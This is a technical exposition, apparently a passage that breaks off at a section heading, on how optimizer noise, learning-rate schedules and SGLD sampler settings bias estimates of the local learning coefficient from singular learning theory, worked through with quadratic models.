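# How the optimizer's state and the learning-rate schedule affect estimates of the local learning coefficient

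## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of a neural network's loss around a minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Roughly, the LLC counts the independent directions in which the data constrain the network's weights. Researchers estimate it at checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and take rises and falls in the resulting curve as signs that the network has acquired or reorganized some internal structure. The method was first used on small models, but *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications to Pythia language models of up to 6.9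 billion parameters and to a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) of 9 billion. The estimate can also change with the learning rate, for reasons that may have little to do with what the network has learned.

### Loss, minima and degeneracy

Training adjusts a vector $w$ of $d$ weights to reduce a loss. For $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the training loss is

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

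the average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct output. The population loss $L(w)$ is the same average over the whole distribution that the examples came from. Nobody can compute it exactly, so in practice $L_n$ stands in for it. A setting $w^*$ is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss.

A minimum is degenerate if the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a quadratic in some directions, unlike the bottom of a simple bowl, where it rises quadratically in every direction. Neural networks usually have degenerate minima. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's function. The loss is therefore flat along the path traced by this rescaling.

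The LLC measures degeneracy through volume. Draw a ball around $w^*$ small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than $w^*$, and let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is within a tolerance $\delta$ of $L(w^*)$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a result of Watanabe's to show that, as $\delta$ goes to zero,

$$V(\delta) \approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\delta)^{m-1}.$$

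The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$, which is 1 in the simplest cases, matter less. When $m = 1$, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving an already small tolerance. If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ directions, then $\lambda = d/2$, the largest possible value. A lower $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum, which people in this field usually call a simpler solution.

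For example, if $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the points with loss below $\delta$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\delta}$. Its area is $\pi\delta$, where the exponent of $\delta$ is 1, so $\lambda = 1$.

For $L = w_1^2 w_2^4$, the loss vanishes along both axes and the low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the condition $L < \delta$ amounts to $|w_1| < \sqrt{\delta}/w_2^2$. When $|w_2|$ is below $\delta^{1/4}$, every $w_1$ in the square satisfies it; further out, the permitted strip narrows. Adding the two parts gives an area of

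$$4\left[\delta^{1/4} + \sqrt{\delta}\,(\delta^{-1/4} - 1)\right] = 8\,\delta^{1/4} - 4\sqrt{\delta}.$$

For small $\delta$ the first term dominates, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc by a factor of 10,000 but the cross by a factor of only about 10.

Stretching the first example to $L = a w_1^2 + b w_2^2$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, turns the disc into an ellipse of area $\pi\delta/\sqrt{ab}$. Making the bowl a hundred times steeper in both directions makes the area a hundred times smaller at every tolerance, but the area is still proportional to $\delta$, so $\lambda$ is still 1. Curvature changes only the constant $c$. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the three-dimensional version, where $\lambda = 3/2$ whatever the coefficients, to warn against picturing the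 LLC as the breadth of a basin. In general, when the loss is a sum of such terms in separate coordinates, each quadratic direction adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, each quartic direction adds $1/4$, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Lau and colleagues also prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. In practice, estimates of $\lambda$ are not fully independent of scale.

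### The free energy formula

The LLC matters in Bayesian statistics because it appears in the free energy, $F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, where $\varphi$ is the prior over weights. The lower the free energy of a neighborhood of weights, the more posterior probability lies there. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives its leading terms for a whole model, and Lau and colleagues carry the formula over to the neighborhood of a local minimum:

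$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

In the classical Bayesian information criterion, the second term, $(d/2)\log n$, penalizes the number of parameters $d$. In the free energy, the LLC $\lambda$ takes the place of $d/2$. If one minimum has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, their free energies are equal at about 9,100 examples.

The posterior favors the more degenerate minimum until the number of samples passes that threshold, then shifts, possibly quite suddenly, to the minimum with lower loss and higher $\lambda$. By analogy with a series of such shifts, Hoogland and colleagues treat plateaus in the LLC curve of a single training run as boundaries between stages of development. They acknowledge that the connection between Bayesian updating on more data and gradient descent over time is not yet understood.

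### The estimator

The integral in the free energy is out of reach for a network of any size. Watanabe's way around it was to average $nL_n(w)$ over a softened posterior, one that raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$. Watanabe proved that at $\beta = 1/\log n$ this average has the same two leading terms as the free energy itself. Putting the average in place of $F_n$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

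$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

The expectation runs over weights near the checkpoint, with probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

To estimate the local learning coefficient, one samples weights around $w^*$ in a way that favors low loss, averages how far the loss rises above its value at $w^*$, and multiplies by $n\beta$.

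To see why this returns a volume exponent, suppose $w^*$ is a minimum and the volume within tolerance $\delta$ grows as $c\delta^\lambda$, where $c$ depends on the curvature. The amount of parameter space at height $\delta$ is then proportional to $\delta^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler weights each height by $e^{-n\beta\delta}$, so the sampled heights follow a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. The constant $c$ cancels when the distribution is normalized.

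That argument ignores $\gamma$. The theory requires a hard boundary around the minimum, which the method replaces with a Gaussian pull for convenience. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that Watanabe's theorem does not cover the method once this replacement is made, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient stays the same for suitable $\gamma$. The evidence for this conjecture is empirical. Theory gives the true learning coefficient for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched it in models of up to 100 million parameters, both at minima they constructed and at weights they reached by ordinary training.

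To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that resembles training with added noise. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon),$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a random minibatch and the last term is Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. The gradient term pushes downhill, the $\gamma$ term pulls back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the weights moving. The minibatch losses along the way supply the average in the estimator, so each sampling step costs about as much as a training step.

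### What the sampler settings do

The sampling inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling distribution is weighted toward low loss, and it also multiplies the measured loss difference. A larger $n\beta$ keeps the samples' excess loss lower, at around $\lambda/(n\beta)$, which is closer to the limit in the definition, where the loss tolerance goes to zero.

The localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the chain is pulled towards the checkpoint. If the pull is too weak, the chain can drift to a region of lower loss, and if it is too strong, it outweighs the gradient and the samples carry little information about the loss. In the quadratic formula that Ji and colleagues give, a direction contributes close to its full $1/2$ only when its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and much flatter directions contribute very little. They also report that there may be no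 good setting of $\gamma$ for large language models. Standard localization lets the samples move each weight by several times its own magnitude, which changes the model's predictions, while a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions produces samples that reflect almost nothing but the pull.

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the SGLD step size $\epsilon$ is the setting that matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the chain unstable, so that the estimate is too high or the calculation overflows. They suggest computing the acceptance probability of a related sampler that corrects its own numerical errors, and tuning $\epsilon$ until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks and found plain SGLD hard to tune,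 because a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at the step sizes where its error was near zero. A variant that rescales each weight's step by a running average of squared gradients did best, partly because its failures are obvious when the step is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned sampler of this kind.

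Chain length is the number of SGLD steps, and burn-in is the early steps that researchers discard. Every chain starts at the checkpoint, so its early losses are too low to represent the distribution, and including them lowers the estimate. Researchers usually plot the loss along the chain and wait until it stops rising. Even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain for deep linear networks and for ResNet18, an image classifier. Hoogland and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps for a small transformer trained on linear regression problems. They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so that neighboring estimates share the same noise and the curve looks smoother.

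The settings in these two papers differ by orders of magnitude. The first column below gives the settings for the ResNet18 experiment in which Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate, with $n\beta$ calculated from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The other two columns come from Hoogland and colleagues.

| Setting | ResNet18 | Two-layer language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
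| $n\beta$ | about 4,600 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| $\gamma$ | 1 | 100 | 13.3 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| SGLD batch size | 2,048 | 100 | 1,024 |
| Steps per chain | 3,000 | 200 | 5,000 |

Only the first column follows the prescription $\beta = 1/\log n$, which becomes impractical for large datasets. As the dataset grows, $n/\log n$ grows almost as fast, and $\epsilon$ has to shrink to keep the gradient step stable. The injected noise shrinks more slowly than the step, but Hoogland and colleagues found that the gradient term still eventually suppresses it. They then needed larger batches to reduce the minibatch noise and longer chains to cover the neighborhood. They recommend $n\beta = m/\log m$, where $m$ is now the SGLD batch size. For the language model's batches of 100, this gives the 21.7 in the table. The regression model's 66.7 is less than half of what the same rule would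 give, and less than a thousandth of $n/\log n$ for its dataset of about a million samples.

It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy. In Watanabe's theorem, any constant multiple of $1/\log n$ yields the same $\lambda$ to leading order, but the theorem does not cover an $n\beta$ that stays fixed while the dataset grows. At $n\beta = 21.7$, an estimate of 50 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 2.3 above the checkpoint's, which is far above an infinitesimal tolerance. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) offers a more favorable view, in which lowering $\beta$ shifts the estimate towards coarser patterns in the data. Under either view, absolute values from different settings are not comparable, and most authors compare estimates within a single setting.

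### The optimizer and its schedule

Training has its own step size, the learning rate $\eta$, which is unrelated to $\epsilon$. In plain stochastic gradient descent, each step subtracts $\eta$ times the minibatch gradient from the weights. Most large runs change $\eta$ according to a schedule. It rises from near zero to a peak during warmup, stays there during a constant phase, and falls during decay, often to near zero. Some schedules skip the constant phase.

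Momentum replaces the current gradient with an accumulation of recent ones, which smooths the path. The optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that persistently large gradients do not produce outsized steps. These running quantities make up the optimizer's state.

The formula for $\hat\lambda$ does not include the optimizer's state or the learning rate used in training. It uses only the weights from the training run, so two checkpoints with identical weights have the same expected estimate, even if one optimizer was about to take a huge step and the other had stopped. (An adaptive sampler does keep running averages, but it builds them from the gradients it computes while sampling.) The optimizer's state and the learning rate therefore affect the estimate only through their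 effect on the weights. A high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating at a loss above the local minimum, and decaying it lets them move closer to that minimum.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but the formula for $\hat\lambda$ can be evaluated at any $w^*$, and researchers routinely do so throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that typical checkpoints are not local minima of the population loss. They find it surprising that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, and they describe the theory as an open problem. In their own runs, they obtained stable estimates once the localization was strong enough. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, is stricter and calls the result away from a minimum "a finite-scale response rather than an LLC estimate".

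The term $L_n(w^*)$ makes the estimate difficult to interpret at an ordinary checkpoint. It equals the lowest nearby loss when $w^*$ is a minimum, but at an ordinary checkpoint it also includes the excess loss, which is the difference between the checkpoint's loss and the loss at the nearest minimum. Because the formula subtracts $L_n(w^*)$, a larger excess loss tends to produce a lower estimate, sometimes even a negative one.

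When $\hat\lambda$ falls between two checkpoints, the network may have moved to a more degenerate solution, which is the usual interpretation. It may instead have stayed at the same solution, but with weights whose loss is further above the minimum. The curvature may also have changed, which does not affect $\lambda$ but can shift an estimate made at finite $n\beta$ and nonzero $\gamma$. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates in ResNet18 networks trained at higher learning rates and concluded that those networks were simpler, but a higher learning rate could plausibly cause any of these three changes.

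## What the estimator returns at a point that is not a minimum

When localization is weak, a long SGLD chain settles at an average loss of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$ above the minimum, wherever in the basin it starts. The estimator measures that average from the checkpoint instead of the minimum, so

$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - n\beta \times \text{excess loss}.$$

The estimate is too low when the checkpoint's loss is slightly above the minimum, and negative when that loss exceeds the sampler's average loss. This argument doesn't require a quadratic loss, so it also covers degenerate minima. It does require weak localization and a long chain, and published settings often depart from both. Solving a case exactly helps show what happens then.

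### A quadratic loss with an offset

Take a single direction in which the loss is $L(w) = L_{\min} + \tfrac12 h w^2$. The minimum is at zero and the checkpoint is at $u$. Write $s = n\beta h$. The sampling distribution is then

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac12 s w^2 - \tfrac12\gamma (w-u)^2\right\}.$$

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with variance $1/(s+\gamma)$ and mean $\gamma u/(s+\gamma)$. Let $x = s/(s+\gamma)$, which is close to 0 when the pull towards the checkpoint dominates and close to 1 when the loss dominates. The mean is then $(1-x)u$, so the samples are centred between the checkpoint and the minimum.

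The average of $w^2$ is the variance plus the square of the mean. Multiplying the sampler's average excess loss by $n\beta$ therefore gives

$$\tfrac12 s\left[\frac{1}{s+\gamma} + (1-x)^2u^2\right] = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 s u^2 (1-x)^2.$$

The checkpoint's own excess loss, multiplied by $n\beta$, is $\tfrac12 s u^2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\hat\lambda = \tfrac12 x\left[1 - s u^2 (2-x)\right].$$

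If the loss is quadratic in every direction, the full estimate is the sum of these contributions over the eigenvectors of the Hessian.

When $u = 0$ and localization is weak, the direction contributes $\tfrac12$, as the theory predicts. Stronger localization reduces this to $\tfrac12 x$ even at a true minimum, which makes the estimate depend on curvature. An offset subtracts a further $\tfrac12 s u^2\, x(2-x)$. Since $x(2-x)$ is at most 1, the offset lowers the estimate by at most $\tfrac12 s u^2$, which is $n\beta$ times the excess loss. The reduction reaches this bound when localization is weak enough for the sampler to move all the way down to the minimum.

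### How large the reduction can be

How much a given excess loss affects the estimate depends on $n\beta$. Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta = 21.7$ for their language model, and at that value an excess loss of 0.05 lowers the estimate by up to about 1.1. With $\beta = 1/\log n$ and 5 million training examples, $n\beta$ is about 324,000, and the same excess loss lowers the estimate by up to about 16,000. Cancelling an LLC of 50 takes an excess loss of 2.3 in the first case, but only 0.00015 in the second.

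Even a reduction of 1.1 is not always negligible. Hoogland and colleagues divide the language model's training into five stages. The estimate rises by 26.4 in the first and 22.5 in the second, but falls by only 1.57 in the third.

A larger $n\beta$ therefore keeps the samples closer to the low-loss limit but also multiplies the error from an offset. Researchers may raise $n\beta$ unintentionally. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) computes its estimates with the devinterp software library, whose default $n\beta$ follows the batch-size rule that Hoogland and colleagues recommend. Under that rule, someone who raises the batch size from 100 to 1,024 to reduce noise also raises $n\beta$ from 21.7 to 148, so the maximum amount by which a given excess loss can lower the estimate becomes almost seven times larger.

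### Shorter chains and stronger localization

It might seem that an offset could do little harm if the sampler never moved far from the checkpoint. One way to restrain it is to stop the chain early. With $\gamma$ near zero and small steps, the chain's mean moves towards the minimum as $u\,e^{-\epsilon s t/2}$ after $t$ steps, while its variance grows as $(1 - e^{-\epsilon s t})/s$. Putting both into the estimator gives

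$$\hat\lambda_t = \tfrac12\left(1 - e^{-\epsilon n\beta h t}\right)\left(1 - n\beta h u^2\right).$$

Only the first factor depends on time. It starts at zero and approaches 1, so a short chain returns a small estimate whether or not there is an offset. The second factor contains the offset. Averaging over the steps after burn-in changes only the first factor.

Stronger localization also shrinks the estimate by lowering $x$, but it increases the relative error. The fraction lost to the offset is $su^2(2-x)$, which grows from $su^2$ under weak localization to almost $2su^2$ when localization dominates. The table below shows the effect for one direction with $su^2 = 0.4$.

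| Sampler | Estimate at the minimum | Estimate at the offset | Lost to the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak localization, long chain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Weak localization, first factor only 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 40% |
| Strong localization ($x = 0.1$), long chain | 0.050 | 0.012 | 76% |

Solving the model with both the localization strength $\gamma$ and the chain length $t$ shows that the offset in that direction lowers the estimate by between $su^2$ and $2su^2$ for any $\gamma$ and $t$.

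*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model, made with different samplers, varied by orders of magnitude as $\gamma$ changed. A small absolute effect of the offset may therefore only mean that the sampler settings have shrunk all the estimates.

Estimates can rise during training, and stay positive throughout, even when the minimum has not changed. Suppose the learning rate falls and the weights settle closer to the same minimum, so that $su^2$ drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The contribution of this direction then rises from 0.30 to 0.45 under weak localization. Under the strong localization in the table, it more than triples, from 0.012 to about 0.04.

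### Why stability is not enough

Researchers usually check that their estimates are repeatable, or that they don't depend on the sampler's step size or budget. These are sensible checks on the sampler, but in the quadratic model an estimate can pass all of them and still have a large offset.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses chains of 500 steps with $\gamma = 10{,}000$. It reports running the estimator five times at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of one model, with a standard deviation across runs of less than 5% of the mean. This is good evidence that random sampling error is small, but the repeats at each checkpoint start from the same weights and so have the same offset, which the standard deviation does not measure. With $\gamma$ this large, a direction contributes more than half of its full $\tfrac12$ only if $n\beta h$ exceeds 10,000.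 Flatter directions are in the regime where the relative error is up to twice as large.

At the other extreme, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, set $\gamma$ to 0.01 and $n\beta$ to 30. They ran chains of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500, and looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate was constant. In the short-chain formula, the estimate plateaus once $e^{-\epsilon n\beta h t}$ is negligible. The factor $1 - n\beta h u^2$ doesn't contain $\epsilon$, so the plateau is equally flat whether that factor is 0.3 or 1.

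A larger sampling budget does not remove the offset either, because the estimate converges to a value that includes it. *Dead-Direction Signatures* compares its usual budget with one about nine times larger and finds the same ratios between estimates before and after a transition, within the variation across seeds. This comparison tests only whether the estimates have converged.

A better sampler doesn't help with this problem either. The variant of SGLD that rescales each weight's step also gave steadier curves when Hitchcock and Hoogland applied it to individual attention heads. In the quadratic model, though, rescaling the step along an eigenvector only changes how quickly the chain relaxes in that direction, and the estimator subtracts the same checkpoint loss whichever sampler is used.

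### The slope at the start of the chain

A more direct check is whether the loss rises or falls as the sampler leaves the checkpoint. We can work this out for any smooth loss, without assuming it is quadratic or knowing where the minimum is.

At the first step, the pull towards the checkpoint is zero, because the chain is still there. The step is then $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} n\beta \nabla L$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. Expand the loss to second order around the checkpoint and average over the noise. Movement along the gradient lowers the loss by $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} n\beta |\nabla L|^2$. The noise raises it by half the variance times the sum of the curvatures, which is $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{tr} H$, where $H$ is the Hessian. To leading order in $\epsilon$, the expected change per step is

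$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr} H - n\beta\,|\nabla L|^2\right).$$

If the bracket is negative, the sampler initially lowers the loss, so a short chain will return a negative estimate. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the trace cannot be negative, so a negative bracket proves that the checkpoint is not a minimum of the loss the sampler uses.

Estimating both quantities takes little compute compared with running a chain of thousands of steps. Hoogland and colleagues computed the Hessian trace throughout training for their regression transformer, using a batch of 1,024 samples and a standard software library. The squared length of a minibatch gradient is too large on average, because it includes the minibatch noise. Taking the inner product of gradients from two independent batches avoids this bias.

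The ratio $n\beta|\nabla L|^2/\operatorname{tr} H$ is more useful than the sign alone when the trace is positive. It gives the fraction of the initial rise that the gradient cancels. A ratio of 0.3 means that the estimate from a very short chain is 30% lower than it would be with the same curvature and no gradient. For a long chain with strong localization, a similar expansion gives

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\left(\operatorname{tr} H - 2n\beta\,|\nabla L|^2\right),$$

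so the same gradient costs twice as much, and the estimate turns negative once the ratio passes one half.

However, the slope can be positive even when the checkpoint is not at a minimum. Both expressions weight each direction by its curvature, so an offset in a flat direction has little effect at first. Suppose there are two directions, with $s = 100$ and $s = 1$, and the checkpoint is at the minimum in the steep direction but displaced in the flat one, with $su^2 = 5$. The loss rises at first because the steep direction dominates the trace. A chain long enough to relax only the steep direction returns about 0.4 and looks nearly converged. A much longer chain with weak localization returns $-1.5$, while the correct value at the minimum is 1.

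Conversely, a large offset in one steep direction may make the loss fall at first, and noise in many flat directions may later raise the estimate above zero. The slope is best used as a test for one kind of failure over a short chain.

### Where real networks depart from the model

The quadratic model assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere. At an ordinary checkpoint, it may curve downwards in some directions, and then there is no nearby minimum along them from which to measure an offset. The equilibrium formula still works for negative $h$ if $\gamma$ is larger than $n\beta|h|$, with $u$ now measured from the top of the curve. Its contribution is negative for every $u$. Even exactly at the top, where the gradient in that direction is zero, it is

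$$-\frac{n\beta|h|}{2(\gamma - n\beta|h|)}.$$

Along a direction of negative curvature $h$, if the localization strength $\gamma$ is smaller than $n\beta|h|$, the chain keeps moving away until the shape of the loss changes. This could be one reason Hoogland and colleagues needed sufficiently strong localization to get stable estimates throughout training. With strong localization, the contributions from these directions are finite and small, but still negative.

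Real basins also have directions so flat that no practical chain explores them. At the settings of Carroll and colleagues, as measured by the first factor in the short-chain formula, the chain has moved 98% of the way to equilibrium by the end of burn-in along a direction with curvature 1, but only 4% along one with curvature 0.01. If most of a checkpoint's excess loss lies in such flat directions, the reduction will fall well short of the worst-case bound of $n\beta$ times the excess loss, because the sampler can't recover most of that loss in the time it has.

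Finite steps introduce an error in the other direction. For a full-gradient chain with weak localization, the exact discrete calculation replaces the $\tfrac12$ at the minimum with

$$\frac{1}{2(1 - \epsilon s/4)},$$

which grows as the step gets larger and diverges at $\epsilon s = 4$. A step that is slightly too large can therefore hide an offset by raising the estimate that the offset has lowered.

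The analysis so far ignores minibatch noise. If the minibatch gradient has variance $v$ along some direction, the noise adds $(\epsilon n\beta/2)^2 v$ to the injected variance $\epsilon$, so it matters when $\epsilon (n\beta)^2 v/4$ is not small compared with 1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD, using batches of 32, with a full-gradient sampler that corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. However, the checkpoint was the true parameters that defined the task, so the comparison supports ignoring minibatch noise at a minimum in a small network but provides no evidence about the effect of an offset.

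### Two causes of negative estimates

A true LLC is never negative, so a negative estimate is the clearest sign of an error. Lau and colleagues distinguish two causes. The checkpoint may not be near a local minimum, so the sampler moves downhill from it. Or the checkpoint may be at a local minimum, but the sampler leaves for a different region with lower loss.

The quadratic model describes sliding, which meets no barrier and so happens in every chain at about the same time. To escape, a chain must first cross or go around a region of higher loss. Its loss typically rises to a plateau and then drops, at different times in different chains. Comparing the loss traces of several chains is therefore a reasonable way to distinguish sliding from escape, although a network can have both problems at once.

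Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, attributes negative estimates entirely to the first cause. The networks learn to satisfy a differential equation, here the heat equation, by reducing how much their output violates it. Barajas-Solano argues that a negative estimate means the chain visited a substantial region with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the checkpoint was not a minimum. This plausibly explains why early checkpoints in these runs gave small and possibly negative estimates. Estimates at later checkpoints settled at about 9.5 across the batch sizes and learning rates tested. But the argument does not always hold, because a chain that starts at a local minimum can also escape to a region with lower loss.

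The same experiments also provide a check on the role of $n\beta$. The loss in these networks is the squared violation of the equation divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a noise level chosen by the researcher. Barajas-Solano rejected $\sigma = 0.01$ because it often led to negative estimates, and used $\sigma = 1$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the loss by 10,000, which has the same effect on the estimator as multiplying $n\beta$ by 10,000.

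One of the trained networks had an average squared violation of $1.854 \times 10^{-5}$. This cannot fall below zero, so it also limits the excess loss. With 256 evaluation points, $n\beta$ is about 46, and the most that an offset could subtract is 0.0004 at $\sigma = 1$ but 4.3 at $\sigma = 0.01$. That would not cancel an estimate of 9.5 by itself, but a network with a little over twice the violation could have an offset large enough to do so. (These estimates come from the No-U-Turn Sampler, not SGLD, but the subtraction is the same.)

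*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small autoencoder that compresses six features into two dimensions. Its loss surface has many known critical points, with different loss values. With a uniform step size of 0.001 and 500 steps, the estimates were negative at some of the more degenerate critical points. Chen and colleagues traced these negative estimates to chains that had escaped to another configuration with lower loss, and found that smaller steps helped.

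They then tuned the step size for each group of critical points, ran ten chains from each point, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. The remaining estimates ranked the critical points in the order that theory predicts. For the most degenerate group, they used 10,000 steps of size 0.0000005, so the total sampling time (the number of steps times the step size) was 0.005 instead of 0.5. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the chains a hundredth of the time to escape.

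The 5% rule works well in a model this small, but it would detect offsets poorly in a larger one. Suppose the loss is quadratic and localization is weak. With $\lambda = 1$, an offset triggers the rule once it lowers the estimate by about 0.05. With $\lambda = 50$, the sampled losses cluster much more tightly around their average, relative to its size, so few fall far below it. The checkpoint's loss must be high enough to lower the estimate from 50 to about 11 before 5% of the sampled losses fall below it.

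### Why the usual remedies suit escapes better

For chains that move into a region of lower loss, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger $\gamma$. They caution that smaller steps and shorter chains may explore too little. In these cases, they ultimately recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and gradually reducing the step size while lengthening the chain, so that its loss still levels off.

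A shorter chain, smaller steps and a stronger pull toward the checkpoint all make sense as ways to prevent escapes. A shorter chain has fewer chances to cross a barrier, and smaller steps are less likely to jump over one through numerical error. The pull is especially effective against distant regions because its penalty grows with the square of the distance. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 adds 4.5 to the penalty at a distance of 1, which makes a point there about 90 times less likely relative to the checkpoint. At a distance of 0.1, it adds only 0.045. A moderate $\gamma$ can therefore keep the sampler out of a better basin while barely affecting its movement within its own.

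When a checkpoint is offset from a nearby minimum, a pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to keep the sampler from sliding to the minimum also keeps the noise from exploring, so both effects shrink together. Shortening the chain, or reducing the step size without adding steps, brings a negative estimate closer to zero but doesn't correct its sign. Reducing the step size and lengthening the chain to match lets the sampler move all the way down to the minimum, so the estimate more accurately reflects the full reduction of $n\beta$ times the checkpoint's excess loss over the minimum.

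*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives practical support for this. It estimates the LLC for agents that learn to reach a goal in a grid, using regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of the usual loss. According to its appendix, when localization is weak, $n\beta$ is high and the step size is small, the sampler can end up "training the model", spending much of its time at parameters that perform better than the checkpoint. The quadratic model explains all three conditions. Weak localization lets the sampler move towards better performance, a high $n\beta$ magnifies the effect, and a small step size removes the upward error that might otherwise have hidden it.

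Some negative estimates may persist whatever the sampler settings. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) restricts the estimator to parts of a small trained network. For a whole feed-forward block, it obtains a stable estimate of 147 ± 2. For a single dead unit, the estimate is negative and no sampler setting calibrates it. One quadratic direction contributes at most $\tfrac12$, so if the loss at the chosen point exceeds the minimum along that direction by more than $1/(2n\beta)$, the contribution is negative at every chain length and every $\gamma$. This could explain the dead unit's negative estimate, but so could sampling noise, because the coefficient is so close to zero.

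Discarding negative estimates does not remove the bias. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every run within a comparison and removed the occasional negative or divergent estimate by hand. They report that these cases were too rare to change the curves. But an offset that lowers an estimate from 200 to 150 leaves it positive, so the biased estimate stays in the average.

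## How far above a minimum the optimizer sits in each phase of the schedule

A checkpoint sits above the minimum largely because of gradient noise. Each minibatch gives a slightly wrong gradient, and the learning rate determines how far that error moves the weights. A schedule can therefore change this height, and so the estimate of the local learning coefficient, even if the solution stays the same.

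### The steady offset of SGD

Take a single direction with curvature $h$ and its minimum at zero. Plain SGD changes the offset by

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,(hu + \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the error in the minibatch gradient. If the gradients of single examples have variance $C$ along this direction, the average over a batch of $b$ examples has variance $C/b$. Once the variance $V$ of the offset stops changing, it satisfies $V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2 C/b$, so

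$$V = \frac{\eta C}{bh(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta C}{2bh}.$$

The approximation holds when $\eta h$ is well below 2, the value at which SGD becomes unstable. The expected excess loss is $\tfrac12 hV \approx \eta C/(4b)$. The curvature cancels because the weights stay closer to the minimum in steeper directions, but the same displacement raises the loss more there.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) derive the version for many directions. They assume Gaussian noise of constant covariance, a learning rate small enough to treat time as continuous, and a quadratic loss. On a linear regression problem, the spread they predicted closely matched that of actual SGD.

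With $\eta = 0.1$, $b = 100$ and $C = 1$, the excess loss is 0.00025 per direction. This lowers each direction's contribution of $\tfrac12$ by at most 0.005 at $n\beta = 21.7$, but could lower it by 81 at $n\beta = 324{,}000$.

### If the optimizer were a thermal system

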